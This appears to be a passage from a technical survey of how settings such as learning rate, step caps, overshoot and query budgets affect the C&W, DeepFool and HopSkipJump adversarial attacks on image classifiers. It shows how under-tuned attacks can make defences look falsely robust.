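Compared with the long C&W run, the short runs gave distances 16% to 23% larger on MNIST, 6% to 11% larger on CIFAR-10, and 2.4 to 3.4 times as large on ImageNet. The large increase on ImageNet would be expected if the first step overshoots and 100 iterations are too few to correct it, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

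Even the long run did not find the smallest possible perturbations. On ImageNet, its median was 25% higher than that of DDN with 1,000 iterations. It took over 35 hours for 1,000 images, while DDN with 100 iterations did better in about ten minutes. A large iteration count therefore does not guarantee a small attack gap.

Short runs weakened targeted attacks more, and much of this effect was not visible in the mean distance. With the hardest target label for each MNIST image, the single run of 100 iterations had a mean distance of 2.61, close to the long run's 2.54, but it succeeded on only 31.7% of images, while the long run succeeded on all of them. The four steps of 25 iterations succeeded on 69.9%, with a mean distance of 5.01.

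Defended networks may need even longer runs. Both Rony and colleagues and Brendel and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. Rony and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations per search step, and C&W's median distance was 2.11, or 1.1 times DDN's. In Brendel and colleagues' study, where the sensitivity tests ran for 1,000 steps, it was 3.24, or twice DDN's. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 1.03 in both studies. A shorter budget in the second study would explain this pattern, since black pixels change slowly under C&W, which limits the attack mainly on MNIST. But the studies also differed in their C&W settings and number of repetitions, so the budget is only a likely cause.

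### What a wrong learning rate costs

Brendel and colleagues measured the sensitivity of C&W directly, on the six models that they used to compare it with their own attack. They ran each attack for 1,000 steps per image with eight settings and five repetitions, and took the smallest change found across all of these as the baseline. They then removed parts of this effort:

- Using a single setting for each model instead of eight cost about 4% in performance.
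- Using one setting and one repetition cost roughly 15% to 19%.
- Using the same setting on every model cost C&W a further 16%, while their own attack lost nothing more.
- A learning rate ten times away from the best one cost C&W almost 50%. Larger errors made it fail completely.

For L2 attacks, they measured performance by the median distance. If a 50% loss in performance means a 50% larger distance, the median of 0.75 that C&W found on the defended CIFAR-10 network would become about 1.1. The model would look much more robust, though only the learning rate had changed.

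The small penalty for dropping from eight settings to one applies only to a setting chosen well for the model in question. The 16% figure is closer to the penalty for reusing a setting from another study, and even that figure comes from the best compromise for these six models. The 50% figure does not separate learning rates that are too high from those that are too low, which need different remedies. More iterations can make up for a low rate, but a high rate leaves the image jumping around the boundary however long the run lasts.

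They also plotted distance against the number of queries, using the best setting for each model and query budget. Even with this tuning, C&W often needed several hundred iterations to get close to its final distance, compared with 10 to 20 for their own attack.

The best learning rate depends on the purpose of the attack. Mopuri and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and judged the attack by how badly it disrupted the network's output, for instance by how far the original label fell in the network's ranking. Higher learning rates did better on these measures, but above 0.1 the pictures became heavily distorted, so they settled on 0.1. That rate is reasonable for studying disruption but would be a poor choice for measuring the smallest distance, since the first step on a mid-grey photograph of 299 by 299 pixels could have a length of 26.

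The learning rate can also depend on c. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* sets it to 0.01/c and allows 2,000 iterations for each combination of settings. With plain gradient descent, this rule would keep the penalty term's steps the same size for every c. With Adam, the steps shrink as c grows, from 0.1 at c = 0.1 to 0.0001 at c = 100. Shorter steps may well help at large c, where the attack is greediest.

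They also reduce how much a pixel can change. At c = 20, the largest constant tried on MNIST, the rate is 0.0005 and ω can move by about 1 over 2,000 iterations. If the program uses the tanh curve, as Carlini and Wagner's does, black pixels would hardly change at that constant. Only the runs with smaller constants could then produce the changes of up to 0.3 that the study was meant to find.

### When a short run makes a defence look good

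Some evaluations use the number of iterations as a measure of attack strength. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) ran C&W for 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations to draw curves of accuracy against attack strength, and for 100 iterations to draw curves of accuracy against distance. The attack-strength curves apply only to the learning rate used, because ten iterations can move a mid-grey pixel by 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.01 and by 0.38 at 0.1.

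A short run can also change the conclusion about a defence. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) tested MNIST networks whose hidden weights and activations take only the values +1 and −1. Such networks need little compute to run, and their outputs change abruptly, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker. Galloway et al. used the CleverHans version of C&W to run targeted attacks of increasing length on binary and ordinary networks, with and without adversarial training.

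Adversarial training appeared to help the binary network considerably when the attack ran for between 10 and 100 iterations. By 1,000 iterations, binary networks with and without adversarial training both had an accuracy of 19%, give or take 3 points. A study that stopped at 100 iterations would therefore have wrongly reported that the defence worked. Nearly all of the ordinary networks were already at zero accuracy after 100 iterations. An iteration count that is enough for one kind of network can thus be far too low for another, even on the same dataset.

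Galloway and colleagues also tested a binary network in which some weights are set at random each time it processes an image, so the attack faces a slightly different network at every iteration. The smallest version kept 71% accuracy after 100 iterations but only 38% after 1,000. In their conclusion, they nevertheless give 71% as the accuracy against the best attack with full access to the network, and compare it with 1.8% for the best ordinary network.

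They describe 1,000 iterations as Carlini and Wagner's recommendation, although Carlini and Wagner themselves used 10,000. They had a practical reason to stop at 1,000, since these attacks took about 100 times as long as training the networks without adversarial examples. But the attacks had no distance limit, so the remaining accuracies of 19% and 38% are better read as signs that the attack was still failing than as evidence of robustness.

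## DeepFool's step cap and overshoot

DeepFool has two main settings, the step cap and the overshoot. The step cap is the maximum number of iterations, and the overshoot is the factor by which the attack stretches the change to get the image across the boundary. DeepFool needs no constant c or learning rate because it calculates the length of every step from the network's scores and gradients. On ordinary networks it usually finishes long before the cap, and the overshoot adds only about 2% to the distance. On some defended networks, though, whether the attack finds an adversarial example at all depends on the cap.

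### From a flat boundary to a curved one

Suppose there are only two labels, and the sign of a linear score f(x) = w·x + b decides between them. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane. The shortest change that brings the score to zero points along w:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

Its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖. This is the same distance g/‖w‖ that C&W approaches by trial and error in the linear example above.

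A network is not linear, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeat the calculation. They replace f with the linear function that has the same value and gradient at the current image, move to the nearest point where that function is zero, and start again from there. The loop ends when the label changes. With a single pixel, this would be Newton's method for finding a root.

With more labels, each wrong label k has its own boundary. If k₀ is the original label, the attack calculates two quantities for every k at each step:

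f′ₖ = fₖ − f_k₀ and w′ₖ = ∇fₖ − ∇f_k₀.

DeepFool then moves towards the label with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖, which may not be the label with the second-highest score. The chosen label can change from step to step. The L-infinity version divides |f′ₖ| by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w′ₖ, and moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's entry in w′ₖ.

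Multiplying all logits by a constant scales f′ₖ and w′ₖ equally, so the step stays the same. If the pixel range changes, the step scales with it. DeepFool therefore avoids the dependence on units that can make a short C&W search fail on every image.

### The attack stops at the first wrong label

DeepFool returns the first misclassified point it reaches, without refining it. Raising the step cap can turn a failure into a success, but it cannot shrink a perturbation the attack has already found. If the attack succeeds on every image within 50 steps, caps of 50 and 5,000 give identical results. In C&W, by contrast, further iterations can keep shrinking the perturbation.

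Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their algorithm as greedy and do not claim that it finds the smallest change. It can go past the boundary or reach it at a point that is not the nearest one. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, looked for both errors on CIFAR-10. When they scaled down DeepFool's changes on a ResNet-18 network, the share of misclassified images did not drop sharply until the changes were about 90% of their original length. If the changes had been the smallest possible, the share would have dropped immediately.

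To check the direction, they measured the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient at the final image. The cosine should be close to 1, since the shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle. It was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger network.

Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, continues where DeepFool stops. It projects the perturbation onto the gradient at the misclassified point. If this restores the original label, it runs DeepFool again from there. On WRN-28-10, the median L2 distance fell from 0.26 to 0.09, while the average number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 25. So extra steps do help if the attack uses them to correct its direction.

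### Where 50 and 0.02 come from

The DeepFool paper uses an overshoot of 0.02 but no step cap. The loop runs until the label changes, which took fewer than three iterations in the paper's experiments. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four iterations on state-of-the-art classifiers.

The usual cap of 50 steps probably comes from DeepFool's official code. *deepfool.py*, a GitHub program that appears to be a copy of the official Python version, sets the cap to 50, the overshoot to 0.02 and the number of labels considered to ten. *FUNN* (Vigouroux and Picard, 2018) attributes the 50 iterations to the original article, but the number does not appear there, and the program contains no explanation for it. The cap looks like a generous safety limit for an attack that normally needs three steps, and there is no sign that anyone chose it with defended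 networks in mind.

A comment in the program also describes the overshoot as a termination criterion "to prevent vanishing updates", and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lists a DeepFool parameter under that description without using the word overshoot. A reader could easily mistake the overshoot for a tolerance, such as a minimum step length.

### A boundary that DeepFool approaches but does not cross

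A one-pixel example shows how updates can shrink toward zero. Let f(x) = x³ and start at x = 1, so the boundary is at 0 and the true distance is 1. The gradient is 3x², so each step has length x³/(3x²) = x/3 and leaves two thirds of the remaining distance. After n steps the image is at (2/3)ⁿ, which is always positive, so it never crosses the boundary.

The article's loop tests this unstretched point and applies the overshoot only after the loop has ended. On this function, in exact arithmetic, it would run forever. If the program tests the stretched point inside the loop instead, the attack succeeds as soon as

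(2/3)ⁿ < η/(1 + η),

where η is the overshoot. With η = 0.02 this happens at step 10, and with η = 0.000001 at step 35. A cap of 20 would therefore turn a success into a failure if someone reduced the overshoot to get a slightly shorter change.

*deepfool.py* tests the stretched point and also calculates the next gradient there, which stretches every step by 2%. Each step then leaves 66% of the distance to the boundary, so stretching alone would never take the image across. The image crosses only because the program also adds 0.0001 to the length of every step before stretching it.

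| Version | Steps on x³ | Length of the final change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the unstretched point, no cap | never stops | none |
| Tests the unstretched point, stretches by 0.02 after a cap of 50 | 50 | 1.02 |
| Tests the stretched point, overshoot 0.02 | 10 | 1.002 |
| Tests the stretched point, overshoot 0.000001 | 35 | 1.0000003 |
| *deepfool.py*, overshoot 0.02 | 20 | 1.00005 |

The added 0.0001 is a fixed length, so the number of steps in this program depends on the pixel scale. On a scale of 0 to 255, the same example takes 33 steps instead of 20.

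A flatter function can require more steps than the cap allows. With f(x) = x⁹ on the original scale, *deepfool.py* would need 59 steps. After 50 it has covered more than 99.8% of the distance, but the label has not changed, so the attack has failed. The program then returns the change and the number of steps, but not whether the label changed. Anyone who doesn't check the label will record a distance for a failed attack. The error is tiny in this example, but on another image the attack might stop far from any boundary, and the recorded distance would no longer be an upper bound.

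### What happens when the cap binds

Vigouroux and Picard give a rare measurement of the cap's effect. They trained two auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on MNIST. One learned to perturb images, and the other learned to reconstruct the originals despite the perturbations. They then trained a classifier on the second network's compressed features and attacked it with the Foolbox version of DeepFool. Its success rate depended heavily on the number of steps:

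| Norm | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.54% | 1.35% | 15.25% |
| L-infinity | 4.13% | 89.20% | not reported |

On a comparable classifier without the defence, the 50-step attacks succeeded on 94.41% of images in L2 and on all of them in L-infinity. The defence therefore looks almost perfect in both norms at the usual cap. By 200 steps, it no longer does in L-infinity, and in L2 the attacks' success rate was still rising at the largest number of steps tried.

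Their results with other attacks also suggest that DeepFool missed adversarial examples. An attack that sets one randomly chosen pixel at a time to its minimum or maximum value succeeded on 4.72% of images, almost nine times as many as L2 DeepFool with 50 steps. Vigouroux and Picard found this surprising because changing one pixel is a much cruder method. Simple gradient attacks that allowed large changes succeeded on close to 100% of images.

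The mean distance is particularly misleading here. The 50-step run succeeded only on the few images that were already almost on the boundary, so the mean among successful L2 attacks was 0.0075, compared with 0.73 at 1,000 steps. This makes the stronger attack appear to need changes about a hundred times larger.

Vigouroux and Picard also compare their classifier with MagNet, a defence that detects adversarial images or moves them back towards natural ones. L-infinity DeepFool with 50 steps succeeded on 0.6% of images against MagNet and 4.13% against their own method. Given the jump to 89.20% at 200 steps, these figures are weak evidence of which defence is better. MagNet's 0.6% might also rise with a higher cap. Vigouroux and Picard recommend testing DeepFool with several numbers of steps and complain that studies of defences seldom do so.

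Even the 89.20% success rate at 200 steps doesn't measure robustness at any particular distance, because the article doesn't give the size of the changes at that setting. The changes in the few successful L-infinity attacks at 50 steps already had a mean L2 length of 1.13, and a network that resists small changes can still be fooled by large ones. The rise in success does show that the 4.13% at 50 steps isn't evidence that few adversarial examples exist.

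### What a binding cap says about the gradients

Needing more than 50 steps is odd behaviour for a method like Newton's. The convergence proof by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose that the gradient is never shorter than ζ near the image, and that β limits how fast it changes from place to place. After a step of length s, the score can differ from zero by at most βs²/2, because that is the largest possible error of the linear approximation. The next step is therefore no longer than

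βs²/(2ζ).

If β/(2ζ) is 1, a step of 0.1 is followed by one of at most 0.01 and then one of at most 0.0001, so three steps are normally enough. The proof covers two labels and requires the boundary to be close enough to the starting point. It guarantees that the attack converges to the boundary but not that it crosses it, so some overshoot is still necessary.

The cubic example violates the condition on ζ because its gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary. When an attack reaches the step cap on a real network, the gradients probably either nearly vanish or change so quickly that the linear approximation is useless beyond a very short distance. Successive steps may even point in different directions and partly undo each other.

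Suppose that each step leaves the same fraction of the remaining distance to the boundary, and that the program tests the stretched point with an overshoot of 0.02. If the attack first succeeds on an image between steps 50 and 200, each step must leave roughly 92% to 98% of the remaining distance, so the linear approximation places the boundary about 13 to 51 times closer than it really is.

An evaluator cannot tell from the step count alone whether such a network is robust. The boundary may be close but hard to reach with these gradients, or it may be far away. Repeating the attack with a higher cap distinguishes the two cases only if the success rate eventually levels off. Otherwise the evaluator needs a different attack, preferably one that doesn't rely on the gradient.

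### Limits on the candidate labels

At each step, the full algorithm needs one gradient for every label, or 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. *deepfool.py* saves time by considering only the ten labels with the highest scores on the original image, which are the original label and nine wrong ones. It never updates this list. CleverHans also considers ten labels by default. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten labels, so the limit has no effect there.

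On ImageNet, a DeepFool program that considers only the ten top-ranked labels can miss the nearest boundary. Suppose the second-ranked label trails the top label by 2 and its gradient difference has length 2, while the eleventh-ranked label trails by 4 with a gradient difference of length 8. The linear distances to their boundaries are 1 and 0.5, so the program heads for the farther one.

For a linear classifier, the limit can only make the change longer. In a deep network, a different first direction might lead to a shorter change, so the limit could lengthen or shorten the change for a single image. Labels excluded by the limit still count as errors, since the loop ends whenever any wrong label has the highest score.

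Other choices that articles seldom mention also affect the recorded distances. The article's algorithm and *deepfool.py* do not keep pixels within their valid range, so they can report a distance for an invalid image, whereas CleverHans has settings for the smallest and largest pixel value. If the network already mislabels an image, *deepfool.py* measures the distance to the boundary of that wrong label, but the version in THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool* returns the image unchanged, at distance 0. One of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks mislabelled 22.6% of the test images, so this choice could shift its mean distance considerably.

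### How much longer DeepFool's changes are

DeepFool's reputation for long changes owes a lot to the article that introduced C&W. Carlini and Wagner re-implemented DeepFool and compared it with their own L2 attack, and on CIFAR-10 its mean distance was five times as large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later compared the two attacks on newer networks, using the C&W settings of Rony and colleagues:

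| Measured by | Network | DeepFool | C&W | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (means) | MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner (means) | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner (means) | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (medians) | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (medians) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
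| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (medians) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.2 |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (medians) | MobileNet with a form of pooling | 0.93 | 0.24 | 3.9 |

The last row has the largest ratio in their article, so none of their measurements reproduces the factor of five. They also ran DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture as Carlini and Wagner's and got a median distance of 0.15. This is so far below 0.85 that the re-implementation is the most likely cause of most of the gap, even though a median and a mean are not strictly comparable and the two groups trained their networks separately.

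One possible explanation is that the re-implementation used probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner write that DeepFool fails on distilled networks because the gradient of the output probabilities is almost always zero, which suggests that their version used that gradient. The original DeepFool article refers only to the classifier's outputs, while a comment in *deepfool.py* specifies logits.

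The difference matters even for a linear model with two labels. If the correct label leads by z logits, the gap between the two probabilities is tanh(z/2), and DeepFool's first step has length sinh(z)/‖w‖ instead of z/‖w‖. For the image with a lead of 4 and ‖w‖ = 4 from the C&W example, the first step has length 6.8, although the boundary is at distance 1. The label changes, the attack stops, and it reports 6.8 plus the overshoot. A lead of about 3.6 would be enough to overestimate the distance by a factor of five. This mistake would produce errors of about the right size, but the example doesn't prove that Carlini and Wagner's version made it on ordinary networks.

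DeepFool does better on simpler networks. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, calculated the exact smallest changes for 50 images on two small MNIST networks. DeepFool's distances averaged 1.12 and 1.14 times the minimum, compared with 1.03 and 1.07 for C&W. On six larger CIFAR-10 networks without convolutions, they compared both attacks with their own, which starts from DeepFool's result and improves it. DeepFool's distances averaged 1.05 to 1.21 times those of their attack, and C&W's averaged 1.07 to 1.09 times. DeepFool did better than C&W on the two networks with a single hidden layer.

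MNIST networks with adversarial training were harder for DeepFool. On one of them, its changes were 2.1 times as long as the reference on average and 26 times as long in the worst case. Croce and Hein leave out of these averages the 49 of 1,000 images on which DeepFool failed. On another robust MNIST network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median change of 5.31 for DeepFool and 1.26 for the augmented Lagrangian attack. DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of images on that network, and C&W on less than 5%.

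Because the overestimate varies so much, DeepFool can exaggerate the effect of a design choice. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. With pooling, the median perturbation rose from 0.40 to 0.90 (125%) under DeepFool, but from 0.18 to 0.25 (39%) under C&W.

### Searching for the boundary afterwards

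A binary search between the original image and the adversarial example can remove the part of DeepFool's error that comes from running past the boundary. The line between the two images must cross a boundary, and the search finds a crossing using only the model's labels. Croce and Hein add this search because DeepFool's result is usually not on the boundary. Duda, Nowicki and Scherer (2025) likewise propose a refinement stage that shortens DeepFool's final change without computing more gradients.

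The search made little difference in Croce and Hein's study. They report its effect on 79 images from an adversarially trained MNIST network, chosen because their own attack had done clearly worse than C&W on them. C&W's distance was on average 0.500 times DeepFool's before the search and 0.511 times after it. The search shortened DeepFool's changes by about 2%, which is what undoing the overshoot alone would achieve. They were still about twice as long as C&W's, because a search along a fixed line cannot correct the direction of the change.

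The search helped more on deeper networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network and three with adversarial training, and DeepFool's median L2 distances fell by 15% to 19%:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with search | SuperDeepFool with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Trained by Rony and colleagues | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
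| Trained by Augustin and colleagues | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Trained by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

An overshoot of 0.02 can account for only about 2% of the distance, so most of the reduction must come from final steps that went well past the boundary. The first row also differs from the 0.26 that the same article reports elsewhere for DeepFool on an ordinary WRN-28-10, and the reason is unclear.

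Augustin and colleagues' network is the most robust of the four under DeepFool, with or without the search. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's network is the most robust under SuperDeepFool and under three of the four other attacks that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran on these models. Under the fourth, the network trained by Rony and colleagues is the most robust by a narrow margin.

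## HopSkipJump's evaluation counts and query budget

Because HSJA has access only to labels, it estimates the gradient's direction by requesting the labels of many slightly different images. More queries lead to shorter distances. In the original experiments, the median distance on ImageNet after 1,000 queries per image was almost 12 times the median after 20,000. An HSJA distance therefore means little unless the study also reports the number of queries. The settings that control this number are easy to misread.

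### One iteration

Starting from a mislabelled image, the attack of Chen and colleagues repeats three operations, here for the L2 version:

1. **Search for the boundary.** The attack requests the label of the midpoint between the original image x and the current adversarial image. If the label is wrong, the midpoint becomes the new adversarial end of the line, and otherwise it becomes the new correctly labelled end. The halving stops when the remaining fraction of the line is no larger than a threshold θ. The adversarial end is the new current image, xₜ.
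2. **Estimate the gradient direction.** The attack adds B random vectors of length δ to xₜ, one at a time, and requests the label of each of these probes.
3. **Take a step.** The attack moves xₜ along the estimated direction by ‖xₜ − x‖/√t, where t is the number of the iteration. If the label there is correct, it halves the step until the label is wrong.

The step usually moves the image further from the original, but deeper into the region of wrong labels. The next boundary search then moves it back toward the original along a different line, ideally to a boundary point closer to the original than the previous one.

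The estimate in the second operation is

g = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b,

where u_b is a random vector of length 1, φ_b is 1 if the probe xₜ + δu_b has a wrong label and −1 if it does not, and φ̄ is the mean of all the φ_b. The L2 version steps along g/‖g‖. The L-infinity version uses only the sign of each entry of g, and its boundary search lowers a common limit on all pixel changes.

Subtracting φ̄ matters because the boundary search always stops slightly on the adversarial side. Suppose that 90 of 100 probes have a wrong label. Without the subtraction, each vector would have a weight of 1 or −1, and the 90 would dominate the average. With φ̄ = 0.8, the 90 get a weight of 0.2 each and the other ten get −1.8 each, so the total weights of the two groups balance. If all the labels agree, the formula gives zero. In that case, two library versions, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack*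 and Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, use the average of the random vectors, which points in an arbitrary direction.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold and the probe length from d, the number of values in the image:

- θ = d^(−3/2) for L2 and d^(−2) for L-infinity
- δ = D/d, where D is the distance of the adversarial image from the original before the boundary search

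The probes must be long compared with the gap that the search leaves, or nearly all of them will land on the same side of the boundary, but short enough for the boundary to look flat. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a point on the boundary, a term proportional to δ²d² bounds the direction error caused by curvature. Making δ proportional to 1/d therefore stops this bound from growing with the image size.

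### How good the estimated direction is

With a flat boundary and xₜ exactly on it, we can calculate roughly how accurate the estimate is. A random unit vector has an average component of √(2/(πd)) across the boundary, in one direction or the other. The labels correct the signs, so these components add up. The components along the boundary mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of length about 1/√B in the average. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

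√(2B / (2B + πd)).

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image, d | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Cosine with 100 probes | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Cosine with 707 probes | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Queries per boundary search, L2 | 15 | 18 | 26 |
| Queries per boundary search, L-infinity | 20 | 24 | 35 |

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate, and 0 a useless one. Even 707 probes, the number used in the 50th iteration at the usual settings, give a poor estimate of the gradient direction on ImageNet.

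A poor direction can still help when the image is far away. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance 1. The table shows the distance after one full-length step and a return to the boundary, assuming that the error in the direction is unrelated to the image's position:

| Cosine of the estimate | Starting at distance 100 | Starting at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
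| 0.14 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.02 | 47 | 6.4 |

With a cosine of 0.02, the step halves a distance of 100 but increases a distance of 5 to 6.4. The direction has to be more accurate as the image gets closer, so HSJA takes shorter steps and uses more probes in later iterations. In the 50th iteration on ImageNet, the same calculation gives a small improvement, from 5 to 4.87. The published algorithm never rejects a step for increasing the distance, and it returns the last image even if an earlier one was closer. Carlini's C&W program instead keeps the closest adversarial example it has found.

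### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The evaluation count, which is the number of probes in one gradient estimate, grows with the iteration number t:

Bₜ = B₀√t, with B₀ = 100 in all of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Library users meet this rule through several parameters. The table gives their names in ART, one of the libraries that include the attack:

| Quantity | Name in ART | Meaning |
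|---|---|---|
| Initial evaluation count, B₀ | `init_eval` | Probes in the first gradient estimate |
| Maximum evaluation count | `max_eval` | Upper limit on the probes in any one estimate |
| Iterations, T | `max_iter` | Number of rounds of search, estimate and step |
| Total queries | no setting | All labels requested for one image |

The total follows from the other three. As long as no estimate reaches the maximum, the attack spends B₀(√1 + √2 + … + √T) queries on gradient estimates. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

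total for gradient estimates ≈ (2/3) · B₀ · T^1.5.

With B₀ = 100, the total is roughly 17,000 queries for 40 iterations, 24,000 for 50 and 34,500 for 64. Doubling B₀ doubles the total, while doubling the number of iterations multiplies it by 2.8.

The boundary searches add comparatively few queries. For L2, each search needs log₂(1/θ) queries, rounded up, which is 18 on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. Over 50 iterations, that comes to 900 on CIFAR-10 and 1,300 on ImageNet. Each step also takes at least one query, plus one more each time the step size is halved. The total for 50 iterations is about 25,000 on either dataset, which happens to be the limit that Chen and colleagues set in their main experiments.

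The maximum evaluation count limits the probes used to estimate the gradient in each iteration, not the total queries in the attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, describes it as the maximum number of evaluations "for estimating gradient", with a default of 10,000. In each iteration, the code of HEART, a library that extends ART's version, sets the number of probes to the smaller of B₀√t and this maximum. Chen and colleagues also describe the maximum as a per-iteration limit in the README of their own program, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. They tell anyone comparing HSJA with other attacks to count the queries separately, and to raise the number of iterations if they want a larger total.

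With B₀ = 100, the evaluation count would not reach a maximum of 10,000 until iteration 10,000, after about 67 million queries on one image. MindSpore sets the maximum at 1,000, which the count reaches at iteration 100, after about 67,000 queries. Neither limit matters at ordinary run lengths. The number of iterations matters much more. MindSpore's description gives a default of 64 iterations, but the code runs 20, so a user who relies on the description would expect about 34,500 queries for gradient estimates and get about 6,200.

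This misunderstanding can distort a comparison between attacks. Suppose someone wants to compare HSJA with another attack at 1,000 queries and sets HSJA's maximum evaluation count to 1,000. Over 50 iterations the maximum never takes effect, so HSJA uses about 25,000 queries while the other attack uses 1,000.

The maximum does take effect when a user sets it very low. A usage example in HEART's documentation runs 50 iterations on CIFAR-10 images with both evaluation counts set to 10. Every estimate then uses ten probes, for a total of 500 instead of about 24,000. By the formula above, the cosine stays near 0.05. These settings are fine for showing that the program runs, but in a robustness study they would give distances that are far too large.

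Two runs with similar query totals can also divide them very differently across iterations. An ART notebook on nbviewer starts with ten probes and prints the distance every ten iterations up to iteration 190. By then, the gradient estimates have used about 17,500 queries, roughly as many as in a run of 40 iterations starting from 100 probes. The last estimate uses 137 probes in the notebook and 632 in the 40-iteration run. Chen and colleagues never varied B₀, so their experiments can't show which division is better.

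### How far the distance falls

Chen and colleagues ran HSJA on 1,000 correctly classified images from each smaller dataset and 100 from ImageNet. The median L2 distances for untargeted attacks were:

| Queries per image | Iterations completed (calculated) | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.46 | 0.56 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 1.67 | 0.21 | 2.30 |
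| 20,000 | 42 to 43 | 1.48 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, the median fell by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on ImageNet. Stopping at 1,000 queries therefore exaggerates robustness much more on large images than on small ones.

The query budget can even change which network looks more robust. Dividing the L2 distance by √d adjusts for image size and gives the typical change per value, measured here in steps on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. After 1,000 queries, this change is 2.6 steps on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet network looks more than twice as robust. After 20,000 queries, both figures are about 0.6.

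HSJA converged early on MNIST but had not converged on ImageNet at the limit of 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the decision boundary. The cosines calculated above support the role of input dimension. The ImageNet median of 0.84 is also four times the 0.21 that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found with C&W on another ResNet-50, though the two networks may have had different weights.

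Targeted attacks need many more queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median targeted distance was 71.99 after 1,000 queries, 38.79 after 5,000 and 10.95 after 20,000. The last figure is 13 times the untargeted median at the same budget. Changing an image to one particular label requires a larger perturbation than changing it to any wrong label, but probably not one 13 times larger. C&W's mean distances on ImageNet were 0.96 for targeted attacks and 0.32 for untargeted ones, a factor of three. Much of HopSkipJump's larger factor probably comes from stopping the targeted search too early.

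Chen and colleagues use C&W's 0.96 as a benchmark and report that HSJA performs comparably on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But this compares untargeted HSJA with targeted C&W, and they acknowledge that targeted HSJA can't match C&W on ImageNet within 25,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks are targeted, HSJA needs 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match C&W's average of 0.33. Even there, the HSJA figure is a median and the C&W figure is an average, presumably from different networks.

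### Comparing attacks at equal queries

Chen and colleagues compared HSJA with three other attacks that use only labels. Boundary Attack tries random changes and discards those that restore the correct label. Opt Attack turns the search for the closest boundary into a smoother optimisation problem. Limited Attack, which appeared only in the targeted L-infinity tests, estimates gradients from substitute scores. HSJA had a smaller median distance than Boundary Attack and Opt Attack in every comparison at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, across six networks, two norms, and both targeted and untargeted attacks.

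Whether Boundary Attack or Opt Attack came second depended on the budget. These are the untargeted L2 medians:

| Network and queries | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet, 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
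| ImageNet, 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

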